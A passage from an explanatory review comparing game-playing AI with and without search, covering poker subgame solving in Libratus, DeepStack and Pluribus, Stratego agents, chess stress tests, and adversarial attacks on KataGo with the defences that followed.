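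The two models were similarly accurate, so model accuracy can't explain the difference. Chang and colleagues attribute it to the value function, which learns to predict what happens if the policy chooses the next action. When a planner chooses the actions instead, the training data come from the planner's choices. The value function then has to estimate the value of actions it has little data on, and it tends to overestimate them. When the team added planning to MR.Q, its value estimates became much too high on nearly every task.

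To fix this, they trained ten value functions and always used the lowest estimate. With this and a few smaller changes, the planning agent scored 0.58 on HumanoidBench tasks with robot hands, compared with 0.31 for the original MR.Q. On DeepMind Control it scored slightly lower, 0.81 compared with 0.84. The agent also used planning to choose actions during training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if the finished agent stopped planning.

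*MODIP* (2026) describes a cleaner test on an agent whose policy learns partly from data that its planner collects. Planning at test time greatly improved results on HalfCheetah and two sets of kitchen tasks, but the policy alone did almost as well on two walking and hopping tasks.

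## Theory and matches in poker and other hidden-information games

Unlike a chess program, a poker program has to consider how the players reached the position it is analysing. The cards an opponent is likely to hold depend on how that opponent has been betting, and a good opponent bets according to what the program seems to hold. A search that starts from the visible position alone, as MCTS does in chess and Go, leaves out this information.

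The value of a bet also depends on how often a player makes it. A player who seldom bluffs earns money from bluffing, because opponents fold. If the player bluffs with every weak hand, opponents learn to call, and the same bluff loses money. A search therefore has to work out how often to bluff, because the bluff has no fixed value to compare with the value of folding.

### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

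A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option a third of the time. When two players compete and one wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

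*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy σ falls short of this:

exploitability(σ) = u* − u(σ, BR(σ))

Here u* is the player's average result at equilibrium, BR(σ) is the best response to σ, and u(σ, BR(σ)) is the average result against that response. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is as exploitable as a strategy can be, since paper beats it every time. Yet it breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy, so a match between the two would not show the difference in exploitability.

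Poker programs show the same problem. Researchers measure their winnings in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, or mbb. Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizeable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report that two leading programs, Slumbot and Act1, finished within 20 mbb of each other in direct play. They also report results from a test called *local best response*, which uses a program's betting probabilities to work out which cards it could hold, then picks the best reply assuming nobody will bet again. The test won 4,020 mbb from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1, more than four times what each would have lost by folding every hand. These results are only lower bounds on exploitability, since a smarter opponent might win more, and nobody can compute the exact figure for a game this large.

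### Why a program can't solve part of the game alone

In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a small game called Coin Toss to explain the difficulty. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only one player, here called the holder, sees it. The holder can either sell the coin, gaining $0.50 if it landed heads and losing $0.50 if it landed tails, or play on. If the holder plays on, the other player guesses how the coin landed. The holder loses $1 if the guess is correct and gains $1 if it is wrong.

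The guesser should say heads 25% of the time. Playing on then earns the holder an average of $0.50 with heads and loses $0.50 with tails, the same as selling, so the holder averages zero over the whole game. If the selling prices were reversed, the guesser should say heads 75% of the time instead, even though the guessing part of the game would be unchanged. This is why a program can't solve a *subgame*, the part of the game that remains, by looking at that part alone.

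Suppose the program has computed a rough strategy, called a *blueprint*, for the whole game. In it, the holder plays on 75% of the time with heads and 50% with tails. The guesser says heads half the time, says tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays the holder $1. The program now tries to improve the guesser's strategy during play.

*Unsafe* subgame solving assumes that the holder has followed the blueprint. If so, a holder who plays on has heads with probability 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.25) = 0.6, and the guesser does best by always guessing heads. But a holder who notices this can sell every head for $0.50 and play on with every tail for $1, averaging $0.75. This leaves the guesser worse off than the blueprint, which would have limited the holder to $0.50.

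*Safe* subgame solving adds an exit. Before the guessing starts, the holder may take whatever playing on was worth against the blueprint, which is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. The program then looks for a guessing strategy that makes playing on no better than this exit. If the guesser says heads with probability h and never forfeits, that requires

1 − 2h ≤ 0 and 2h − 1 ≤ 0.5

so h must lie between 0.5 and 0.75. One safe method, Maxmargin, makes the smaller of the two improvements over the blueprint as large as possible, which gives h = 0.625.

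| Guesser's strategy | Playing on with heads | Playing on with tails | Holder's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Unsafe: always heads | −$1 | $1 | $0.75 |
| Safe (Maxmargin): heads 62.5% | −$0.25 | $0.25 | $0.375 |
| Optimal: heads 25% | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |

The last column is also the guesser's exploitability, because the game is worth zero at equilibrium. The safe solution improves on the blueprint but is still far from optimal, because its limit for heads is too strict. A holder with heads could have sold for $0.50, so playing on can be worth up to that much without being better than selling. Brown and Sandholm's *Reach* subgame solving raises the limit to that amount, which allows h to fall as low as the optimal 0.25.

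*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) states the general guarantee that a safe solution is no more exploitable than the blueprint it replaces. Unsafe solving lacks this guarantee, though it sometimes works better in practice.

### Libratus

The main test of these ideas was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The game has about 10^161 decision points. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus, the first program to beat top specialists at the game.

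Libratus began with a blueprint for a simplified game. Its developers allowed only certain bet sizes and, in the last two rounds, grouped similar hands together. The 2.4 billion possible hands in the final round became 1.25 million groups. The program then played this smaller game against itself using a form of *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR). For each decision, CFR keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned than the program's actual mix of actions. This total is the action's *regret*, R(a), and in the commonest version the program next chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

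σ(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0)

If calling has a regret of 3, folding 1 and raising −2, the program calls 75% of the time, folds 25% and never raises. In two-player games, the average of these strategies over many rounds approaches an equilibrium.

During a match, Libratus used the blueprint directly only in the first two rounds. From the third round on, it built a more detailed version of the remaining game, with every hand treated separately, and solved it in real time. It solved the game again whenever the opponent made a bet that the plan did not include. The safe method requires an estimate of what each opposing hand is worth, which Libratus took from the blueprint. If these estimates are off by at most Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy available for that part of the game. Libratus also used unsafe solving once per hand, when it first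 reached the third round, because it often worked well there.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in this form of poker. It won by 147 mbb per hand and beat each of them individually. The conditions favoured the humans, who could use software to study each day's hands every evening and coordinate their search for weaknesses. Libratus added responses overnight to the bet sizes the humans used most in the first betting round.

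### What happened with real-time solving removed

Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus with and without its real-time solver against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program. The blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 15. After its rarest actions were removed, a common clean-up step, it won by 18. With full subgame solving, Libratus won by 63. Real-time solving added 71 mbb per hand over the raw blueprint, or 45 over the cleaned-up one. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs by only 12 and 24.

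The blueprint may have done worse against the professionals than the 76 mbb win suggested by subtracting 71 from Libratus's 147. Baby Tartanian8 didn't adapt, while the professionals spent hours a day looking for weaknesses, and a blueprint that groups hands and rounds off bets has many. The test is also biased against play without search, because Libratus's developers made the blueprint coarse in the last two rounds, where they never meant to play from it. A strategy designed to play without search would have divided its memory differently.

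Measurements of exploitability in simplified poker games avoid the problem of choosing an opponent:

| Exploitability (mbb per hand) | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subgame solving | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Safe solving cut exploitability by a factor of more than four in every game. Unsafe solving did best in one game but made the strategy almost ten times worse in another. The gain from safe solving was larger when opponents could use a bet size missing from the blueprint. A program that rounded such bets to the nearest size in the blueprint was exploitable for 1,465 mbb, compared with 119 mbb for one that solved the new situation safely.

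### DeepStack and Pluribus

DeepStack, which a separate team developed at about the same time, has no blueprint. It computes a strategy for the current decision, acts and throws the strategy away. To make this sound, it carries two lists from one decision to the next. One is its own *range*, the probability that it holds each possible hand given how it has played. The other records, for each hand the opponent might hold, how much the opponent could expect to win with it. The second list does the same job as the exit in Coin Toss. At each decision, DeepStack works as follows:

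1. It builds a tree of possible continuations with only a few bet sizes.
2. It runs CFR on the tree. Where the tree stops early, a neural network takes both players' ranges and the shared cards and estimates the value of every possible hand.
3. It draws an action from the resulting probabilities.
4. It updates both lists and discards everything else.

The network needs ranges as input because the public cards alone, unlike a chess position, don't determine the values. Those ranges change with every iteration of CFR, so DeepStack has to run the network repeatedly within a single decision.

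Moravčík and colleagues prove that the exploitability of DeepStack's method is less than k₁·ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the network's error, T is the number of CFR rounds, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. The guarantee doesn't cover the program that played, because that program considered only a few bet sizes. But local best response, which won thousands of milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand from other programs, lost at least 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack.

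DeepStack won 492 mbb per hand against 33 professionals over 44,852 hands, or 486 after correcting for luck. These opponents were weaker than those Libratus faced. They were self-described professionals, few specialised in the two-player game, and only 11 finished their 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin.

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player hold'em. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee against losing, so exploitability in the two-player sense doesn't apply. Pluribus used a blueprint in the first round of betting and mostly searched after that. Its search looked a few actions ahead, then let each player choose among several strategies for continuing, such as the blueprint modified to fold or raise more often, so a plan had to work against opponents who changed their style. In June 2019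 Pluribus played 10,000 hands against 15 professionals, five at a time, and won by a statistically significant margin.

| Program | Computing before play | Computing during play |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | About 1.5 million core-hours and half a GPU-year | One graphics card, 3 seconds per action |
| Libratus | About 3 million core-hours for the blueprint | 50 supercomputer nodes per game, 13 seconds per hand |
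| Pluribus | About $144 at cloud prices, according to *Upping the Ante* | 28 processor cores |

Libratus's real-time solving used another 1.5 million core-hours over the match, or 12.5 per hand. Pluribus, by contrast, shows that search during play can take little computation.

DeepStack can't play without search, because its networks estimate the value of hands and don't choose actions. Libratus therefore provides better evidence of what search added.

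### Brown's estimate

Noam Brown, who built Libratus and Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm, said at the TED AI conference in 2024 that 20 seconds of thinking in a hand of poker helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The Hex experiments suggest that replacing a 64-node search takes only about 34 times as much training. Libratus's blueprint cost roughly $100,000 to compute, so even one of Brown's two factors of 100,000 would have raised the cost to $10 billion.

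Brown has used the poker result to argue for more computation at decision time in other fields. In a 2023 podcast interview with the AI company Imbue, he observed that language-model researchers focused on scaling up training while the computation used for inference stayed fixed.

Brown's estimate is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained a poker program that large. It also describes programs that stored their strategies in tables. In a table, practice with one group of hands doesn't improve play with another, so a finer strategy needs more entries and more practice for each. A neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. The estimate is good evidence that enlarging the tables was not a practical way to match search in 2017, but it doesn't show how much training a network would need.

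### AlphaHoldem

AlphaHoldem is a test of that alternative. To avoid the heavy computation of CFR, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2022) trained a network by self-play to choose an action directly from the cards and bets. Training took three days on one PC. They report that AlphaHoldem beat both Slumbot and DeepStack in a study of 100,000 hands, taking 2.9 milliseconds per decision, over 1,000 times faster than DeepStack.

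Beating Slumbot is weak evidence of a program's strength. Slumbot lost 4,020 mbb per hand to local best response. It also lost more than 730 mbb per hand to *DecisionHoldem* (2022), which uses safe subgame solving, and that is almost as much as it would have lost by folding every hand. Slumbot had placed near the top of a 2016 computer competition, so it probably played well in general but had weaknesses that only some opponents exploited. Beating DeepStack is more impressive, if the version that played was as strong as the original.

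AlphaHoldem also played 10,000 hands against people, and CGTN's *China-developed fast-learning AI equals human hold'em players* (2021) describes it as on a par with professionals. This is hard to confirm because poker involves so much luck. Judging by the spread of results in DeepStack's matches, the uncertainty after 10,000 hands is more than ±450 mbb without a correction for luck, and still about ±85 mbb with a good one.

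All of these are match results, and a program can win matches while being highly exploitable. AlphaHoldem makes it doubtful that strong no-limit poker needs search, but it doesn't show that a network alone can be as hard to exploit as DeepStack.

### Stratego without search

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. A hold'em player can have any of 1,326 hands, while a Stratego player can have any of more than 10^33 arrangements. DeepStack's method needs a value for every hand the opponent might hold, and Stratego has far too many arrangements to give each one a value.

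Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave up search for this reason. Their program, DeepNash, learned by self-play from scratch. Ordinary self-play can go round in circles here, as in StarCraft, so DeepNash's training method changes the reward to prevent this:

r′ = r − η·log(π(a) / π₀(a)) + η·log(π̂(b) / π̂₀(b))

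Here r is the normal reward, π(a) is the probability of the player's action, π̂(b) is the probability of the opponent's action, and π₀ and π̂₀ are fixed reference policies. Each player loses reward for departing from its reference policy and gains reward when the opponent departs from theirs. With this change, learning converges to one pair of strategies, which becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In small games, Perolat and colleagues can prove that these steps lead to an equilibrium.

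DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022, which put it third in the site's all-time ranking. It won at least 97% of its games against every Stratego program that its developers tried. Karl Tuyls, one of the developers, concluded that Stratego "does not require search techniques to solve it", in a report that Slashdot reposted as *DeepMind AI Topples Experts at Complex Game Stratego*. "Solve" is too strong, because Perolat and colleagues did not measure DeepNash's exploitability. Doing so would require finding a best response to it, which is computationally intractable.

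The human opponents were also weaker than the ranking suggests. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most serious players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they have an interest in this criticism, but the championship results support it.

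### Stratego with search

The rival, Ataraxos, searches without listing every possible arrangement of the opponent's hidden pieces. A *belief network* trained on self-play games predicts the arrangement from what has happened so far. Before each move, Ataraxos samples many of these predictions, tries each candidate move and uses its policy to play both sides for up to 40 moves. It averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches, then shifts its move probabilities slightly towards the better moves, as it would have done in training.

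Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him and received $100 for each win, so he had the time and motive to find a weakness. This was a much tougher test than DeepNash's, but one person's attempt to exploit the agent doesn't measure how exploitable it is.

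Sokota and colleagues also measured the same network without search:

| Version of Ataraxos | GPU time per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.004 s | 2095 |
| Small search | 0.26 s | 2169 |
| Search used against Niemeijer | 1.26 s | 2218 |
| Same search, with untrained beliefs about hidden pieces | 1.07 s | 2148 |
| Same search, free to stray from the network's policy | 1.26 s | 1733 |

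Search added 123 points, enough to score about 67 in 100 games against the network alone, but far less than the hundreds of points it adds in chess. Ataraxos assumes that its opponent has been playing as Ataraxos would, much as unsafe subgame solving does. A penalty normally keeps the move that search picks close to the network's policy. Without the penalty (last row), the search exploits quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share, and Ataraxos plays 362 points worse than with no search.

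The network alone might also have beaten Niemeijer. His match score puts Ataraxos about 300 Elo points above him. Subtracting the 123 points attributed to search leaves a lead of nearly 180, which corresponds to an expected score of about 74%. This estimate is rough because the match was short and Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo differences carry over poorly between opponents in Stratego.

Barrage, a faster variant with eight pieces a side, offers direct evidence. The belief network wasn't ready when the matches began, so Ataraxos started without search. It played 50 games against each of three two-time Barrage world champions:

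| Opponent (world rank) | Search | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Sébastien Crot (3) | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Axel Hangg (4) | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Without search, the network won all three series against top players, although its narrow win over Niemeijer could be luck. With search, it scored 67% against him, compared with 55% without it. A difference of that size could also arise by chance in 50 games, but Niemeijer had already seen 50 games of very similar play, which should have helped him.

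In *dou dizhu*, a three-player Chinese card game, Sokota and colleagues' network also beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, even without search, and adding search increased its winning margin.

### Generals.io and Fog of War chess

Plain self-play has also produced a top player of Generals.io, a strategy game in which two armies compete for territory on a grid and each side sees only the squares near its own. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million parameters for seven days on four GPUs, rewarding it only for winning. The agent does no search, unlike DeepStack, which two of the three had helped create. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial.

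The longer match is useful because 256 games gave the human player a real chance to find a weakness, and the player still lost almost three in four. But each turn lasts half a second, which is less time to think than people get in Stratego or poker, so some of the agent's advantage may come from speed.

Search has meanwhile spread to games that once seemed too large for it. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) reached superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. Their method considers only a subset of the situations the players might be in, so it can handle more hidden information than DeepStack's could.

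### Necessary in principle, or just cheaper

In principle, an agent can play hidden-information games well without search. An equilibrium strategy assigns fixed probabilities to the actions in every situation a player can recognise, and a large enough table or network could store them. Even DeepStack, which computes everything during play, would compute the same probabilities each time it faced the same situation. For limit hold'em, a simpler game with fixed bet sizes and about 10^13 decision points, researchers computed a nearly perfect strategy in advance that can be played without search.

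No-limit hold'em was too large for that. One strategy that Moravčík and colleagues tested kept every hand separate but allowed only a few bet sizes. For a version of the game with half the usual chips, it filled almost 2 terabytes and took about 14 processor-years to compute. Local best response still won 2,403 mbb per hand against it by making bets that the strategy did not include. Solving each situation as it arose was by far the least computationally demanding way around this with the methods and computing budgets of 2017.

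Training agents to play without search has since become cheaper, mostly because training methods have improved. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train, while Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, most of it for the policy, which can play without search. Training the policy took 112 GPU-days. Adding search took another 16 to train the belief network, and about 300 times more computation per move. Search raised Ataraxos's rating by 123 Elo points, but nobody has measured how much extra training would have given the same improvement.

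The case for search is still strongest where a strategy must withstand an opponent who studies it. DeepStack and Libratus have evidence of low exploitability, from local best response tests and from small games where researchers could compute exploitability exactly, while the searchless agents have only match records. In poker, at least, researchers could easily give a network like AlphaHoldem's the local best response test that DeepStack passed, because the network outputs the betting probabilities the test needs.

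## Stress tests: deep tactics, unfamiliar positions and adversaries

A rating averages over every position in a game, so it can't show whether a searchless agent plays slightly worse everywhere or fails badly in a few kinds of position. To find out, researchers have tested networks on forced checkmates, on boards unlike their training data, and against opponents trained to exploit them. A network can fail these tests because it lacks search or because of what it learned in training. The clearest way to tell is to add search to the same network and see whether the failure disappears, which would mean the lack of search caused it. If the failure persists, it comes mostly from training.

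### Forced mates

In a mate in N, one player can force checkmate within N of their own moves. Miłosz and colleagues tested Chessformer's policy on mates in one to four from a set introduced in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, and on mates in five from Lichess. The network failed a puzzle if any of its moves gave up the forced mate.

| Mate in | Positions | Solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
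|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 4,465 | 58.0% | 75% |

To solve a mate in five, the network has to find the first move and then solve the remaining mate in four. It solves 58.0% of mates in five and 77.2% of mates in four, so it finds the first move about 75% of the time (58.0 / 77.2) if the remaining mates are as hard as those in the mate-in-four test. This estimate suggests that the network fails more often on longer mates partly because they require more correct moves and partly because the first move is harder to find.

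A mate in N takes N moves by the attacker and N − 1 by the defender, or 2N − 1 plies. With 30 legal moves per turn, a mate in one has 30 possible continuations, a mate in two has 27,000 and a mate in five has about 20 trillion. A search can skip nearly all of them, because many attacking moves are checks that allow few replies, and it can keep going until it reaches the mate. Chessformer makes a single pass through 15 layers for every position, however long the mate. If a mate takes more steps than the network can work out in one pass, it has to rely on similar patterns from its training. Longer mates also vary more, so the network may have seen fewer similar examples. The decline in accuracy fits both explanations.

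Search probably finds most of these missed tactics. With 400 simulations per move, an older Leela network solved almost every Lichess puzzle, although that test did not sort puzzles by depth.

Training also accounts for some of the failures. Fine-tuning Chessformer without search fixed a little under a fifth of its failures on mates in four. A smaller Leela network sometimes finds a winning move in its middle layers but then discards it. Networks occasionally miss even mates in one. *Tracing the Thought* describes a position in which the same network that Miłosz and colleagues tested could mate in one with its queen. It gave the mate a 28.8% probability and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns that played no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Limited depth can't explain this error, but such errors are rare, occurring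 in about 12 of 20,000 positions.

The test also counts some harmless choices as failures. Leela's network learned from game results, which, like the ChessBench labels, don't reward a faster win, so it may pass up a forced mate for another winning move.

Go has a similar test in the *ladder*, a long forced sequence in which one player chases a group of stones across the board. Whether the group escapes can depend on a single stone far away. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolutional layers, which mostly process nearby points together, with transformer layers, which can connect distant ones. The paper reports 80.0% accuracy in predicting ladder outcomes, compared with 59.2% for the standard design. A better architecture can therefore recover some deep tactics without search.

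### Why better puzzle-solving can mean weaker play

When Miłosz and colleagues trained Chessformer further on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8% but its rating fell by about 258 Elo. The tactical improvement was real, because the team had left every test puzzle out of the training. The network failed about half as many puzzles as before, and its accuracy on puzzles rated 2400 or higher rose from 60.0% to 68.0%.

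Neither version searched, so the whole loss came from the extra training. The researchers attribute it to the training positions, which came from a fixed collection instead of the network's own games. A network trained only on puzzles can get worse at the quiet moves most game positions require, and then reach positions where its sharper tactics no longer help.

Other networks show that puzzle accuracy is a poor guide to strength. One of the team's unsuccessful self-play versions solved 83.1% of puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original. In the ChessBench tournament, the smallest transformer and Leela's policy both solved about 89% of puzzles, yet Leela's policy was rated 267 points higher. Puzzles can show that a searchless network misses tactics, but not how much those misses lower its rating.

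### Boards unlike the training data

A chess engine that searches can calculate in positions nobody has played before, because it applies the rules to whatever position it receives. But a network that plays without search may have learned habits that work only in familiar positions. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tests for this using a 270-million-parameter transformer trained to copy Stockfish's best moves from the ChessBench data.

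The team first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, and they made up less than half a percent of the data. They then tested the network on positions of these kinds and on several artificial ones, with no outside program to stop it from choosing an illegal move.

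| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

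The network had learned rules that carry over to new boards. In the unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is to protect the king. A pinned piece was on the board in 342 of these puzzles, so the network nearly always handled pins correctly.

The network's choice of moves is harder to judge. It solved 58.8% of the familiar puzzles and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, a gap of that size could arise by chance, although the unfamiliar puzzles had slightly shorter solutions, which should have made them easier. Unlike the puzzles, which usually have only one good move, the other positions may have several equally good ones, so a disagreement with Stockfish is not necessarily a mistake.

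On the boards full of knights, the network played legal moves but showed no sign of a plan. Its move was Stockfish's first choice 2.0% of the time and in Stockfish's top ten 13.8%. Choosing at random among 70 legal moves, a plausible number for such boards, would give about 1.4% and 14%.

Whole games gave a clearer result. In Chess960, the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, which makes memorised openings useless. Mészáros and colleagues had the network play 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish, in both normal chess and Chess960. In normal chess, its rating was about 105 points above its opponents' average. In Chess960 it was about 130 points below, a drop of roughly 240. The rating fell this much even though a full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, so the network did not have to handle the strangest part of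 the opening.

Against players on Lichess, both people and bots, the difference almost disappeared. The network was rated 1550 in normal chess and 1571 in Chess960. The two ratings come from different pools, but its rank fell only slightly, from above 48.5% of players to above 42.9%. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so the shuffled start handicaps them too. Stockfish searches for the best move the same way in both games.

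These results suggest that search makes a player less dependent on familiar positions, but they don't isolate its effect. Stockfish also evaluates positions differently, and the team did not add search to its own network. The network was weak for its size. The ChessBench transformer with the same number of parameters, which learned to value every legal move, solved about 95% of its puzzles. A stronger network might adapt better. Some of the network's results also have causes other than unfamiliar boards or the lack of search. For example, it often draws by repetition because it sees only the current position.

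Horde chess changes the objective as well as the starting position. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network chose legal moves 96.0% of the time but finished last in a tournament against five levels of Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that supports variants. It did better as Black, winning 76 of 250 games compared with 31 of 250 as White, perhaps because capturing pieces is useful in normal chess too. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, because its search looks for checkmate and White has no king. Much of the network's failure therefore comes from its objective. Programmers can give a search engine a new objective by changing its rules, but a network like this one has to learn it from new examples.

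### Adversarial attacks on Go programs

An adversary deliberately searches for the positions an agent plays worst, whereas unusual boards expose weaknesses only by chance. The best evidence comes from attacks on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Like AlphaZero, it learned by self-play and combines a network with MCTS, so attackers could play against the same network with and without search. Its network alone plays about as well as a top-100 European player.

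In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network on any position, but it could not read or change the network's weights. It learned from its own moves in games against KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker beat KataGo's network without search in 99.9% of games, after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules, then passed too, ending the game with a win. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

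The team then attacked the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically gives itself a chance of more than 99% for most of the game and often notices the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but it almost always beats KataGo:

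| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations. With ten million, which take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer, it still lost most of its games against an adversarial program. The weakness must come mainly from training, since such a large search did not remove it. People can exploit it too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

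Search fails here because it depends on the network's value estimates. Suppose the network puts KataGo's chance of winning at 0.99 in every position before the capture and 0.01 in every position after it. If 5% of the simulations reach the capture, the average is still 0.94, so KataGo appears to be winning. Once the search finds the capture, it explores that reply more often and the average falls. By then, it may be too late to save the ring.

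Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, found a related failure in their own copy of AlphaZero. Near the end of a game of Go, its network rated passing as a certain win, although passing would lose. The search eventually lowered the estimate to 0.23, but by then passing had received so many visits that the program chose it anyway. Their attacker succeeded at every level of search they tried, but took much longer to learn against a program that searched more. In chess, it beat only a version from early in training. This is weak evidence that chess programs are safer, because Timbers and colleagues think their attacker won too few games to learn from.

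Search also increased the compute needed to train an attacker against KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early version of the second attacker could beat KataGo after 164 GPU-days of training when KataGo was limited to one simulation per move, which is close to the network alone. The final version, which could beat KataGo with thousands of simulations, had used 2,223 GPU-days. Part of the increase came from the compute needed to play training games against an opponent that searches.

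### Defences that later attacks overcame

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with the dangerous rings as starting points for some of its self-play games, initially 0.08%. The original attack soon stopped working. But after Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the new version, it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations and 17.5% with 100,000.

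Tseng and colleagues tested three stronger defences. The first was a KataGo network from May 2024, which had trained on such positions for well over a year. The second came from nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third was a Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, to test the idea that convolutional networks misjudge large rings because they process the board locally.

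| Defence | Simulations per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 75% |
| Practice on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against an attacker trained to beat it, and all the attacks in the table again relied on rings. The rings differed in ways that hardly matter to a human defender, so the networks had learned to recognise particular examples rather than the general danger. The combined convolutional and transformer network cut the existing attack's average success rate from 70.4% to 23.9%. But a defence against a known attack may still fail against a new one, as KataGo's did.

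More search was a good defence against some of the new attacks. The team separately trained one attacker against the network that the nine rounds produced. This attacker won 81% of games when the network used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The network had learned enough for a larger search to correct its remaining errors. A network playing without search has to rely entirely on what it learned in training.

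Since the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely cause, though they don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake. Training against a variety of opponents, as AlphaStar did in its league, might help. These studies did not include attacks on AlphaStar, OpenAI Five or the strongest searchless chess networks, so they don't show whether those agents have weaknesses as serious as KataGo's.

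## Looking inside chess networks for learned look-ahead

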